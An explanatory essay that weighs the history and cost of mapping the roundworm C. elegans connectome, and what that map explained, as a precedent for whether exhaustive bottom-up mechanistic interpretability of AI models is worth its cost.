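# Connectomics as a cost precedent for reverse-engineering neural networks

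## What is being compared, and the argument in four steps

Connectomics is the making and study of connectomes, maps that show which neurons in a nervous system connect to which others, usually with the number of synapses between them. Work on the first complete connectome, that of a millimetre-long roundworm, began in the 1960s, and neuroscientists have since moved on to fruit flies and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field whose researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition. In both fields, some people want a complete map, meaning an account of every part of a network and how the parts connect.

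The biological maps took a great deal of labour, and neuroscientists still disagree about how much they explained. Some writers on AI argue that if decades of studying a worm's wiring diagram brought only a modest understanding of the worm, perhaps researchers should study broad patterns in a language model's activity instead of trying to trace the model part by part. Whether this argument holds depends on what the biologists wanted from their maps, what they got, and how closely the two kinds of network resemble each other.

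### Neurons, units and a toy circuit

*From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026), an essay by two connectomics researchers, describes neurons, or nerve cells, as links in a relay that runs from the senses to the muscles. Each neuron collects signals through branches called dendrites and passes a result onward through a long fibre called an axon. A synapse is the contact site where one neuron signals to another. Many neurons form synapses with thousands of others.

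An artificial network keeps the general idea but almost none of the biology. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total. The weights are the strengths of the connections. They can be positive or negative, and they stay fixed after training. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input, and it changes from one input to the next.

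An example circuit has three units, A, B and C, attached to two light sensors. L is the brightness on the left and R is the brightness on the right.

- A = L − R, or zero if that is negative
- B = R − L, or zero if that is negative
- C = A + B

With L at 5 and R at 2, A is 3, B is 0, and the output, C, is 3. When the lights are swapped, A is 0, B is 3, and C is still 3.

Suppose the same circuit were made of living cells. Its connectome would list six connections (each sensor to A and to B, then A and B to C) with a synapse count for each. On its own, it would not record whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell. If all six connections were excitatory, C would track the total amount of light instead of the difference, but the connectome would look exactly the same. Jain and Lichtman call the missing molecular and physiological information a critical limitation of traditional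 connectomics. A connectome therefore holds less information than a set of weights does.

### Two questions to ask of the circuit

A researcher taking the bottom-up approach asks what each part does and how the connections between the parts produce the output. She works out from A's weights that it responds only when the left side is brighter. She analyzes B the same way, and then sees that C adds the two. AI researchers usually call what she has found a circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation.

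A researcher taking the population-level approach instead asks what the pattern of activity across A, B and C represents, and how it changes with the input. She can ignore the weights, but she needs a functional recording, which measures what the units do over time. She shows the circuit many pairs of lights and plots each trio of activations as a point in a space with three axes. The points fall on two straight lines that run out from zero, one for a brighter left side and one for a brighter right. She also notices that A minus B always equals L minus R. A minus B is a direction in the space of activations, and she can use it to read off which side is brighter, and by how much, without tracing any connections. Interpretability researchers call L minus R a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network represents in one unit or in a pattern across many.

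Even in this small example, she can decode information that the circuit does not use. The activity shows which side is brighter, but the output C does not depend on it. If she raises A and lowers B by the same amount, C does not change. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a paper on what AI researchers could take from neuroscience, raises the same worry about brain recordings, that successfully decoding information from a population of neurons may reveal little about whether the population uses it.

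*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) brought this division into AI under the names "bottom-up" and "top-down". The paper took the contrast from neuroscience, where the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by connections between particular neurons, and the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and Phan's own programme, representation engineering, means reading and changing a model's behaviour through directions in its activations.

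*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) uses "top-down" in a second sense, for work that begins with a concept or operation people already have in mind and looks for it inside the model. Bottom-up work, in this sense, claims to begin with no theory, so the researcher who plotted activations with no hypothesis was working bottom-up. The term "population-level" avoids this ambiguity. The field also does not divide neatly between the two approaches. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* counts a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic as part of a shift from single neurons to groups, although Anthropic is the laboratory that outsiders most associate with bottom-up work.

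### What could count as understanding

People who argue about whether connectomes explained anything often have different achievements in mind. At least four are worth keeping apart.

The least demanding is a list of the parts. For the toy circuit, the list contains three units, six connections and their weights. The developer of any artificial network has the equivalent in a file. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that such a file amounts to a complete description of the network, but that nobody they knew felt they grasped how the processing worked.

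One can also ask for a prediction of what A, B and C will do, given L and R. Jain and Lichtman propose accurate simulation as one benchmark for understanding a brain circuit. But Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, imagine a model of the brain detailed down to the ion channels. If running that model were the only way to predict behaviour, they would be reluctant to say that anyone understood how the behaviour arises. They prefer a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand a theory when we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. A person passes this test for the toy circuit if she can see at once that equal lights give an output of zero.

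A stronger demand is to predict behaviour under new conditions or interventions. For example, if someone removes B, C responds only when the left side is brighter. A predictor that does well on familiar data can fail badly at this. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on the exchange between neuroscience and machine learning, gives an example. L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, relieves symptoms and also causes headaches, so an algorithm might predict the relief from the headaches. If a painkiller removes the headaches, the relief remains, because the headaches never caused it. Only relations that still hold under such interventions are candidates for a causal explanation.

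Last, one can ask for a statement of the computation that a person can follow. For the toy circuit, "C measures how unequal the two lights are" is such a statement. Lillicrap and Kording think this kind of understanding has so far always required a compact description, and that some systems may not have one. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, and a network that plays Go well may be as hard to summarise as the game itself.

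In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system that clearly separates these achievements, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect, producing a list that Jonas and Kording call a full connectome. With this list they could simulate the chip perfectly. But neither the list nor the simulator contains the explanation a computer science student could give, that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and then adds two stored numbers. Jonas and Kording also mention other criteria for understanding, such as the ability to repair a broken system or to replace one part with a synthetic substitute. They also use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out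 the procedure, which are what a connectome describes. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) apply Marr's levels to the question of what AI safety could learn from brains, and doubt that any one level will be enough.

### The cost argument

The warning from biology can be set out as four premises.

1. Complete maps of nervous systems were slow and expensive to make.
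2. By themselves, the maps delivered little understanding of how those nervous systems function.
3. Artificial networks resemble nervous systems in the respects that matter, meaning whatever made the maps costly and hard to interpret.
4. For the same effort, population-level methods yield more understanding than bottom-up ones.

It would follow that AI researchers should put little of their effort into complete bottom-up maps and more into population-level work.

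No single author seems to have stated the whole argument. The four premises are reconstructed from the views of people who hold one or two of them, some of whom would reject the rest.

The complaints about cost and yield began within neuroscience. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* reports that critics thought mapping the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses would take far too long, and that nobody would know how to interpret the result. They cited the worm as evidence. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, said in a public debate that "our understanding of the worm has not been materially enhanced" by having its connectome.

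Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, apply this complaint to AI most directly. They argue against the view that an exhaustive map of a model's features and circuits would solve interpretability. They say that such maps scale badly as models grow, and that even if they scaled well, the worm shows that mapping an entire connectome is not enough for a meaningful understanding of the system. Their two-sentence rebuttal does not specify which kind of understanding the worm's map failed to provide. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) makes a longer version of the argument, moving from the 6502 chip to the worm and then to large language models. The Transmitter describes mechanistic interpretability as "a sort of connectomics in artificial systems", referring to a 2020 call to trace every neuron in a network.

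Others also claim that population-level methods yield more for the effort. Zou and colleagues write that the Sherringtonian view explained simple mechanisms but had less success with complex phenomena, and that finding circuits in artificial networks takes considerable manual effort. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that years of talent and millions of dollars have gone into mechanistic interpretability with roughly nothing to show for it, so the money should go to top-down work. The essay bases this on the record of AI research and on analogies with meteorology and psychology, not on connectomes. Its writer also works on representation engineering, and so is a participant in the debate.

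A 2022 forum post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, comes closest to making the full argument. It treats biology as the best reference class for large AI models and presents the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a predictive model of the brain, as a warning for Anthropic. It is hard to draw a lesson about wiring diagrams from that project, because it set out to simulate a brain rather than map one. The cause of its failure is also unclear. The post blames a hard limit to prediction in complex systems, but the press report it quotes describes a quarrel over management and the sidelining of cognitive scientists.

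*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay hosted at Stanford, points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that we built, which on the face of it should make them much easier to understand than brains. This is probably the most natural objection to the third premise.

The fourth premise is easier to dispute than it looks. Many people accept some version of the warning about complete maps but recommend something other than population-level methods. Lillicrap and Kording would study how networks learn. Hewitt and colleagues want new words for the concepts that machines use. Seol wants AI systems made of structurally distinct modules, and doubts probing classifiers, a standard way of reading activations, as much as tracing connections. *The limited upside of interpretability* favours coarse models such as game theory, and simple restrictions on what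 an AI system can do. The case that population-level methods are a better investment therefore has to rest on their own record, not just on a poor return from connectomes.

The words "by themselves" in the second premise also need care. Despite their doubts, Jonas and Kording insist that connectomics is useful, because they couldn't have simulated the chip without its wiring list. A map that explains little alone may still make other experiments possible, and many laboratories can use it once someone has paid for it. Dividing the map's price by the insights it produced alone would then understate its value.

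A critic might also judge the two approaches by different standards, faulting the worm's connectome because nobody can state in plain terms how the worm decides to turn, but praising a population-level method because it predicts when a language model's answer is false. The critic would be requiring a statement of the computation from the first and only a prediction from the second. By the stricter standard, the researcher who found that A minus B equals L minus R has not yet explained what the toy circuit is for.

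## Mapping the worm by hand, 1963 to 1986

By the early 1960s Sydney Brenner had helped show how genes replicate and carry information, and he was looking for a new problem. In June 1963 he wrote to Max Perutz, the director of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, that nobody could yet define the elementary steps of development or of the nervous system. He wanted to find those steps through genetics, using a small many-celled animal, and wrote that he would "tame a small metazoan organism" for the purpose. *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration* quotes the letter, which Brenner wrote 23 years before the first connectome was published.

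### Why a worm, and what the map was for

*The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) recounts Brenner's search for an animal that suited genetics, behaved in interesting ways and had a nervous system small enough to describe in full, including every synapse. Only an electron microscope could show synapses, and its field of view is tiny, so Brenner looked for animals about a millimetre long. The fruit fly, with some 100,000 neurons, seemed too complex. He gathered other candidates, some from local pond water, and gave them to an electron microscopist, Nichol Thomson, to slice and photograph.

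Thomson's first pictures of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* were poor because he had sliced a dauer larva, a survival form with a nearly impenetrable skin. Brenner liked the species enough to ask for a second try, and an adult gave clear images. The worm has around 300 neurons, a life cycle of three and a half days and the same set of cells in every individual.

In a 1973 article, Brenner warned that there might be no simple rules linking genes to behaviour. He did not expect a wiring diagram alone to explain behaviour, but it would let him split the problem into how genes specify the structure of a nervous system and how that structure produces behaviour. He planned to collect mutants that behaved oddly and look for what had changed in their nervous systems, so he needed a normal one as a reference.

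White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) finally presented the map in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. Their reason for making it was much the same as Brenner's. They hoped it would help them interpret mutants and so learn how genes build a nervous system. The phrase "The mind of a worm" suggests a grander goal. It was the label on the notebooks that held the manuscript, and the journal's editors then used it as the running head. Critics who complain that the map did not reveal the worm's mind are judging it more by that label than by Brenner's plan.

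### Slicing, photographing and tracing

The team first fixed the tissue by soaking the worms in osmium tetroxide for an hour. Glutaraldehyde would have preserved fine detail better, but osmium used alone made the cell membranes stand out, and a person traces a neuron by following its membrane. The team then cut each worm in half, set the halves in resin and sliced them crosswise with a diamond knife. The slices, or sections, were about 50 nanometres thick, so a whole worm would yield roughly 20,000 of them.

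In the first long series of sections through a worm's head, the bars of the supporting mesh grids hid some of the sections. These gaps prevented a full reconstruction of the nerve ring, a dense loop of fibres around the throat that is the closest thing the worm has to a brain. For later heads, the team used grids with an open slot. They photographed every section of the nerve ring, using four prints to cover each one, but usually only every third section where the fibres ran in simple bundles. The reconstructions used about 8,000 prints in all.

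Brenner had hoped a computer would help with the next stage. In 1969 he hired John White, a new physics graduate who had taught himself electronics, and the laboratory bought a Modular I, a machine the size of a room. It took its input from punched paper tape and came without an operating system. The staff had to write one, then a text editor, a filing system and graphics drivers, before anyone could start on software for neurons. They also built a tablet onto which they could project the micrographs one at a time. A person traced the cell outlines on the tablet, and the computer stacked the outlines into a three-dimensional shape.

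White got the system working and described it in his doctoral thesis, but it never worked well enough for the whole job. The computer, a Modular I, had 64 kilobytes of memory and a 22-megabyte disk, which was too little even though it only had to hold outlines, not images. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a modern scan of the entire worm would fill 4 to 12 terabytes, at least 180,000 times the capacity of that disk. A bigger machine running the same software would still have needed a person to find every outline, because the system was not designed to trace them automatically, which connectomics researchers call segmentation.

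So White and Eileen Southgate, a technician who enjoyed puzzles, did most of the work on paper. They gave each fibre a coloured number and wrote it on the fibre's cross-section in print after print. When two numbered fibres met at a branch, both belonged to the same neuron, so the tracer had to erase one set of numbers and replace it with the other. Ordinary felt-tips and wax pencils were too thick for the smallest fibres, so the tracers used a fine-tipped drafting pen whose ink came off with alcohol.

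After labelling the fibres, they went through the sections again and listed every synapse each fibre made. Each synapse should have appeared twice, once in each partner's list, so they re-examined any that appeared only once.

The most common mistake was swapping two labels while following a long, featureless bundle. Fibres that ran sideways through the nerve ring caused the second most errors. Many fibres are only about 50 nanometres across, according to *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs* (2013), so one that lies flat in the plane of the cut can be almost entirely contained in one or two sections, where its membranes look blurred. The team was surprised that dirt and lost sections caused fewer errors than either.

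White and Southgate usually noticed an error because it produced implausible anatomy, such as a fibre with two cell bodies or none. They also suspected an error when the left and right sides of the worm did not match, or when a fibre abruptly changed its synaptic partners. These checks would probably miss a swap between two similar neighbours, so it matters that the team also reconstructed the most crowded regions in a second animal.

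### One diagram from several animals

None of Thomson's series covered a whole worm. Where two series overlapped, though, the cells and connections were so alike that White and Southgate could match them neuron by neuron and join the series together. Most *C. elegans* are hermaphrodites, which make both eggs and sperm, and the diagram describes a typical adult hermaphrodite. White and colleagues list five series:

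| Series | Animal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| N2T | Adult hermaphrodite | Sense organs of the head |
| N2U | Old hermaphrodite | Nerve ring and the front part of the nerve cords |
| JSE | Adult hermaphrodite | Tail and the rear part of the nerve cords |
| N2Y | Adult male | The stretch of body between N2U and JSE |
| JSH | Larva in its last stage | A second nerve ring, as a check on N2U |

The finished diagram therefore combines four animals, with a fifth as a check. The weakest join is in the middle of the body, where nobody had reconstructed a hermaphrodite, so White and colleagues used neurons from the male. They argued that the male's motor neurons, apart from one sex-specific class, connected in essentially the same way as those further forward in the hermaphrodite. This was a reasonable guess about wiring they had not observed in the hermaphrodite.

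### What the map contained

White and colleagues sorted the worm's 302 neurons into 118 classes by shape and connections, so neurons that differed only in position shared a class. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, 600 gap junctions, where two cells are in direct electrical contact, and about 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, where neurons drive muscles. According to Scientific American, this information let biologists label every neuron as a sensory neuron, a motor neuron or an interneuron, which links the other two. The data on the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, came from a separate reconstruction that two of Brenner's colleagues had published in 1976.

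Brenner liked to answer sceptics by saying, "There are no other wires, we know *all* the wires!" But his own paper claimed only to describe most of the synapses a microscopist could identify in a typical animal, and it listed ways neurons might communicate without any visible synapse. Some chemical messengers drift over long distances to many targets, and electrical effects might also pass between fibres that run side by side. The micrographs also could not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Worm neurons were too small for the electrical recordings that would have settled this, so White and colleagues pointed to *Ascaris*, a much larger roundworm with similar motor neurons, for clues.

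The tracing itself held up well. In the 1990s biologists learned to make chosen neurons glow in living worms, which let them compare the paths of the fibres with the ones White and Southgate had drawn in pen. Emmons, citing a personal communication from two worm researchers, reports that the comparison found one tracing error. This method could confirm the route a neuron takes, but not its synapses.

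### What it cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or about $5 million for all 302 neurons. The estimate covers the whole process, from preparing and slicing the worms through imaging to reconstruction and proofreading, in which people correct tracing errors. It counts only finished neurons, which Schons (2025) defines in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* as fully traced, with all their synapses identified and the errors corrected.

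This estimate is a best guess made four decades later, so it is worth checking against the size of the team and the time they spent. White, Southgate and Thomson formed the core of the team, and Emmons counts 15 years from White's arrival in 1969 to completion, which gives 45 person-years. Assuming, for illustration, that one person costs $120,000 a year in today's money, including overheads, the labour comes to $5.4 million. Other accounts describe about a decade of tracing by hand, and ten years would reduce the total to $3.6 million. So $5 million seems about right for salaries, but it leaves little for microscopes and a computer. At the assumed rate, $5 million covers roughly seven weeks of one person's time per neuron.

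Both calculations depend on which work is counted towards the cost of the map. The same people did a good deal of other work in those years. White built a laser system for killing single cells, and Thomson sliced some 30 mutants for Brenner's genetic programme. The steps in the estimate, however, don't include the search for a species, which would add to the total. The only actual bill Emmons mentions is for printing. The manuscript was about 350 pages over the Royal Society's limit, and publishing it would cost more than £17,000.

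Price per neuron is also an uneven way to compare animals, because some neurons take much more work to map than others. Worm neurons have few branches, and the map contains only about 25 synapses per neuron, counting all three kinds. The worm cost around $650 per synapse. In some other animals, each neuron makes thousands of synapses.

The first premise of the cost argument, that complete maps were slow and expensive, is therefore half right for the worm. The work was slow, and it was expensive per neuron, but $5 million is a modest total for the founding resource of a field. The Human Brain Project cost hundreds of times as much. The worm project needed patience, which few laboratories could have offered. Emmons recalls that the Medical Research Council, which funded the laboratory, let its work go on without periodic review, and that there was little pressure to publish.

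The labour most hindered Brenner's original plan to compare many nervous systems. Each mutant took so much effort that his group could examine only one or a few animals of each kind. Many of their nervous systems were quite disorganised, and with so few examples it was hard to tell which defect had come first.

### Finishing and checking the map

The $5 million paid only for the 1986 map, and other biologists spent decades trying to complete it. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), Varshney and colleagues reported a major gap in the map of the ventral cord, the bundle of nerve fibres that runs along the worm's belly. Researchers who had earlier tried to assemble the full diagram had made up for missing data by assuming, without justification, that several reconstructed neurons were representative of others. The version that Varshney's team produced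 25 years after the original was still only nearly complete, and it left out the pharynx.

Mapping the male took even longer. The male has about 80 more neurons than the hermaphrodite, mostly in the tail, and Brenner's group had published only part of that circuit. Emmons and his colleagues took up the unfinished work in 1999 and published the result in 2012. Emmons writes that a job that had once taken over a decade took two years with the new software. This comparison overstates the software's effect, because his team started from Thomson's old micrographs, which Donna Albertson had already labelled almost completely in the 1970s. The two years exclude the slicing, most of the hand tracing, and the development of the software. Zanichelli and colleagues credit later software of this type with speedups of several orders of magnitude, but Emmons's figures suggest a speedup of about five times.

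In 2019 Cook and colleagues published new connectomes of both sexes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these corrected earlier errors and added a measure of each connection's strength, based on how many consecutive sections a synapse spans. Brittin and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the worm's main mass of nerve fibres, and Witvliet and colleagues (2021) mapped complete brains at five stages of development. Together, these two projects produced about ten datasets.

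The repeat maps could show how much worms differ, which a composite could not. *Toward a more accurate 3D atlas of C. elegans neurons* (2022) criticises the 1986 mosaic for showing a generalised worm and losing the peculiarities of individuals. Witvliet's team found that some chemical synapses differ even between genetically identical animals. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the wiring so consistent that mapping further worms may add little. They may be right, but the 1986 team could compare animals only where their series overlapped, so the later maps were needed to show how far that consistency extends.

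## Four decades with the worm's wiring diagram

A year before the full map appeared, some of its makers used the wiring to explain a behaviour. A worm stroked with an eyebrow hair backs away if touched near the head and moves forward if touched near the tail. *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues, 1985) identified the neurons responsible. White, Southgate, Thomson and Brenner were co-authors, so the team had access to the reconstructions.

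### The touch circuit

Chalfie's team used the electron micrographs to trace connections from six touch receptor neurons to five pairs of interneurons, and from there to 69 motor neurons. These 85 cells make up more than a quarter of the worm's nervous system. The team then used a laser to kill the cells that would have grown into particular neurons, and tested how the surviving worms responded to touch.

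Researchers used the wiring diagram to list candidate neurons and the order in which a signal could reach them, and the laser to find which candidates mattered. The touch receptors also form synapses with many cells that probably have nothing to do with movement, so the diagram alone would have suggested too large a circuit. Using only the laser would have been very slow, because a researcher would have had 302 neurons to try, and more than 45,000 pairs if she suspected that two neurons could substitute for each other. Even then, she would have learned from a missing response that a neuron was necessary, but not where it sat in the pathway.

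According to *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, three of the receptors (the two ALM neurons and AVM) trigger the backward escape, and the two PLM neurons trigger the forward one. The sixth receptor, PVM, responds to gentle touch towards the rear, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the escape. Someone working only from the diagram could easily have concluded that PVM was part of the reflex.

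Biologists later tested the circuit with light. *Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks* describes worms with a light-sensitive protein in their touch receptors. Light on the front of the body made these worms reverse even though nothing had touched them. The reversal weakened when the experimenters also silenced the command interneurons, the cells that receive the receptors' signals and set the direction of movement.

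So the account of the circuit has held up under interventions, and a person can follow it. Touch at the front activates receptors that drive the interneurons for backward movement. That is hard to reconcile with Movshon's remark that the connectome had not materially enhanced anyone's understanding of the worm. But a touch reflex is an easy case, because the experimenter controls the stimulus, can see the response and has only a few steps to trace between them. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, writes that after decades of research the circuits underlying the worm's behaviour are still incompletely described and the functions of many neurons are unknown. He used the newer connectomes of both sexes to suggest what the unstudied neurons might do. Researchers still have to test those suggestions in living worms, as Chalfie's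 team tested the touch circuit with a laser.

### What the diagram omits

Chalfie's team didn't need to know whether each synapse excites or inhibits, because they could watch what the worm did. Anyone trying to calculate the worm's behaviour from its wiring can't rely on such observations. Cornelia Bargmann, who studies worms, and Eve Marder, who studies crabs and lobsters, reviewed the problem in *From the connectome to brain function* (2013). In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Haspel, Boyden and colleagues quote Bargmann and Marder's conclusion that one could not simply go "from the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons".

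For example, two neurons that inhibit each other can behave in different ways even though their wiring diagram is the same. If the inhibition is strong and each cell tires after a burst of activity, they may take turns firing. If neither cell tires, whichever starts first may silence the other for good. If the inhibition is weak, both may stay active.

The wiring diagram does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell, and knowing which transmitter a neuron makes does not always settle it. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of AFD, a neuron that has the molecular equipment to inhibit its partner AIY through the transmitter glutamate but excites it because it also releases neuropeptides, small protein-like messengers. The strength of each connection is also uncertain. Modellers usually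 assume that more synapses mean a stronger connection, but a synapse may do nothing if the receiving cell lacks the right receptors. The diagram also does not show each cell's own dynamics, such as how quickly it responds and whether it is active without input.

Neuropeptides can act as the drifting chemical messengers that White and colleagues had already warned about. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Holly Barker reports that in a 2023 map of this "wireless" network, the worm's neurons had more neuropeptide connections, on average, than synaptic ones. Other substances, called neuromodulators, change how existing connections work.

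The best-known example of neuromodulation is in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Biologists have known its wiring well for decades. Neuromodulators strengthen some of its connections or select some over others, so the same wiring diagram contains several possible circuits.

Marder's laboratory used the ganglion to study how precisely a circuit's parameters must be set. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the part that produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order, using a model with three cells and seven synapses. They made five or six versions of each cell, with different electrical properties, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths. They ran all 20,250,000 combinations. About a fifth produced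 something like the right rhythm. Around 450,000, or 2% of the total, also matched recordings from real lobsters in features such as the length of the cycle and the timing of each burst. Some of these had nearly identical rhythms although their cells and synapses differed widely.

Circuits with different parameters can behave alike, which is called degeneracy. A researcher therefore cannot conclude that her model has the right parameters because it behaves correctly. The 98% of circuits that failed had the same wiring as those that succeeded, so wiring alone does not determine behaviour. But the result is also mildly encouraging for modellers, because if hundreds of thousands of settings work, a useful model may not need the exact values from any one animal.

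### Stimulating neurons one at a time

For a long time researchers could not check the worm's wiring against the activity of its whole brain, because they could not tell which glowing dot in a recording was which neuron. In 2021 Eviatar Yemini and colleagues published a colour code that identifies each neuron. When they compared recordings with the connectome, they found no correlation. Yemini told The Transmitter that the finding was very controversial, but another team replicated it the following year.

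Those studies could compare only neurons that happened to be active, and two neurons may be active together because a third drives both. Randi's team, in Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton, instead activated neurons one by one and watched the rest. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light, glow when calcium rises inside them (a sign of activity) and carry Yemini's colour code. They held each worm still under a microscope and aimed a pulse of light at a different neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes.

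The measurements, made in 113 worms, covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. They took nearly 10,000 stimulations, and the project lasted seven years from conception to completion (Medical Xpress, 2023). That is about half as long as the original map took, so measuring function has not been a quick alternative to tracing the wiring.

Of the neuron pairs tested, 1,310 (6%) passed a strict statistical test for a reliable response. Consistent with the anatomy, directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several synapses apart, and the shortest wired path between responding pairs averaged 2.1 steps. But many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

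A signal can travel by many routes at once, so the team could not compare responses with synapse counts alone. They built a connectome-constrained model, a simulation with its connections fixed by the measured wiring. They took the connection strengths from synapse counts, estimated the signs from gene expression and made standard assumptions about timing. Then they stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the real ones using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. The model scored below 0, which is worse than predicting the same average response for every pair. When the team fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements without adding connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

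Randi's team proposed neuropeptides as part of the explanation. They repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*, which disrupts the release of neuropeptides and some other messengers. The clearest result came from a neuron called RID. In ordinary worms, stimulating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring model had predicted would not respond, but in the mutants those responses shrank or disappeared. Across the head, the team found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in ordinary worms and reliably did not in mutants, which makes them candidates for purely wireless communication.

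The 53 pairs are only 4% of the 1,310, but the true number is probably higher because the test missed any pair that uses both wired and wireless routes. The mutants are more informative. With most of this wireless signalling disrupted, their signals matched the wiring model somewhat better than those of ordinary worms, but still poorly. Randi's team acknowledge that wrong assumptions in the model could account for much of the remaining mismatch. The engineered strain also crawled at roughly a seventh of normal speed, so its neurons may not signal normally.

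### Does the wiring predict activity or not?

Leifer's laboratory followed the atlas with two preprints in late 2024 that seem to point in opposite directions.

*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compared the large-scale organisation of the two maps. An algorithm sorted the same 188 head neurons into groups, first by which neurons are wired to which and then by which respond to which. It found 20 groups in the wiring and six in the signalling. The two groupings scored 0.105 for similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical and about 0 means chance agreement. The clear exception was the pharynx. Its neurons, which have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system, formed a group in both maps. The best-connected neurons also differed between the maps, except for one pair, AVEL and AVER.

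The other preprint, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, describes a model that Matthew Creamer and others fitted to recordings from the atlas. One neuron in the model can act directly on another only if the connectome contains a synapse between them, and the recordings determine the strength of each connection. Creamer's team then stimulated neurons in the model and compared the responses with those of worms they had not used for fitting. The model's predictions matched the worms' responses 92% as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. The model also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through other neurons. It did much worse when the team shuffled the wiring while keeping the same number of connections. Adding connections that the connectome lacks did not help.

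These results are compatible. The 2023 test showed, in effect, that a person could not work out the worm's responses from its wiring and some reasonable guesses alone. Creamer's model shows that the wiring is clearly useful to someone who also has recordings. Dvali's finding fits with both, since neurons that respond together need not be close neighbours in the wiring if signals routinely cross several synapses.

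Randi's team had also fitted strengths and signs to their recordings, but still got poor agreement. Their simpler fitting procedure may explain part of the gap. Creamer's team also changed the standard of success, scoring their model against how well recordings from one set of worms predict those from another. That prediction is imperfect because worms respond inconsistently. If the two sets of recordings correlated at 0.5, for example, a model with a correlation of 0.46 would score 92%. This is a sensible way to judge a model, since no model can predict noise, but a score of 92% doesn't mean that the model can predict 92% of what a worm's neurons do.

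The preprint also leaves the importance of neuropeptides unclear. If wireless signals made up much of the worm's communication, extra connections should have improved the model. Creamer told The Transmitter that wireless signalling might not account for most communication in the worm, but could still be very important for an individual connection. He also said that differences between animals might be hiding some of this signalling.

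Other work supports a role for anatomy. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites recordings in which the wiring diagram's most connected neurons, or hubs, were strongly associated with patterns of correlated activity across the brain. Silencing several hubs at once disrupted those patterns. However, the paper describes the exact relationship between structure, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

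The atlas supports the second premise of the cost argument, that maps alone delivered little understanding. But the shuffled-wiring test shows that the connectome contains information the recordings could not easily replace. Creamer's team gained prediction from it, but not yet an explanation. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who took no part in the work, told The Transmitter that researchers cannot see where the causality in the model comes from. He suggested testing the model on a part of the worm that biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system.

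### Simulated worms

Nobody has yet built a working simulation of the worm, which suggests that the wiring diagram is not enough. OpenWorm, an open-science project, has been trying to build one since 2011. Haspel and colleagues praise it for using good knowledge of the worm's muscles and the physics of swimming, and for starting to catalogue the ion channels in the worm's neurons. For the nervous system, the project had to rely on the published wiring and whatever other data it could find, because nobody had measured how strongly most of the neurons affect one another.

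The volunteers could not fill this gap by adjusting the simulation until it swam properly. Haspel and colleagues call it essentially impossible to estimate the interactions between neurons from behaviour, citing the lobster simulations, in which too many different settings give the same result. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* includes the 1985 touch experiments among the results for validating its models. These experiments are a better test than swimming because a model has to respond correctly when someone removes particular neurons.

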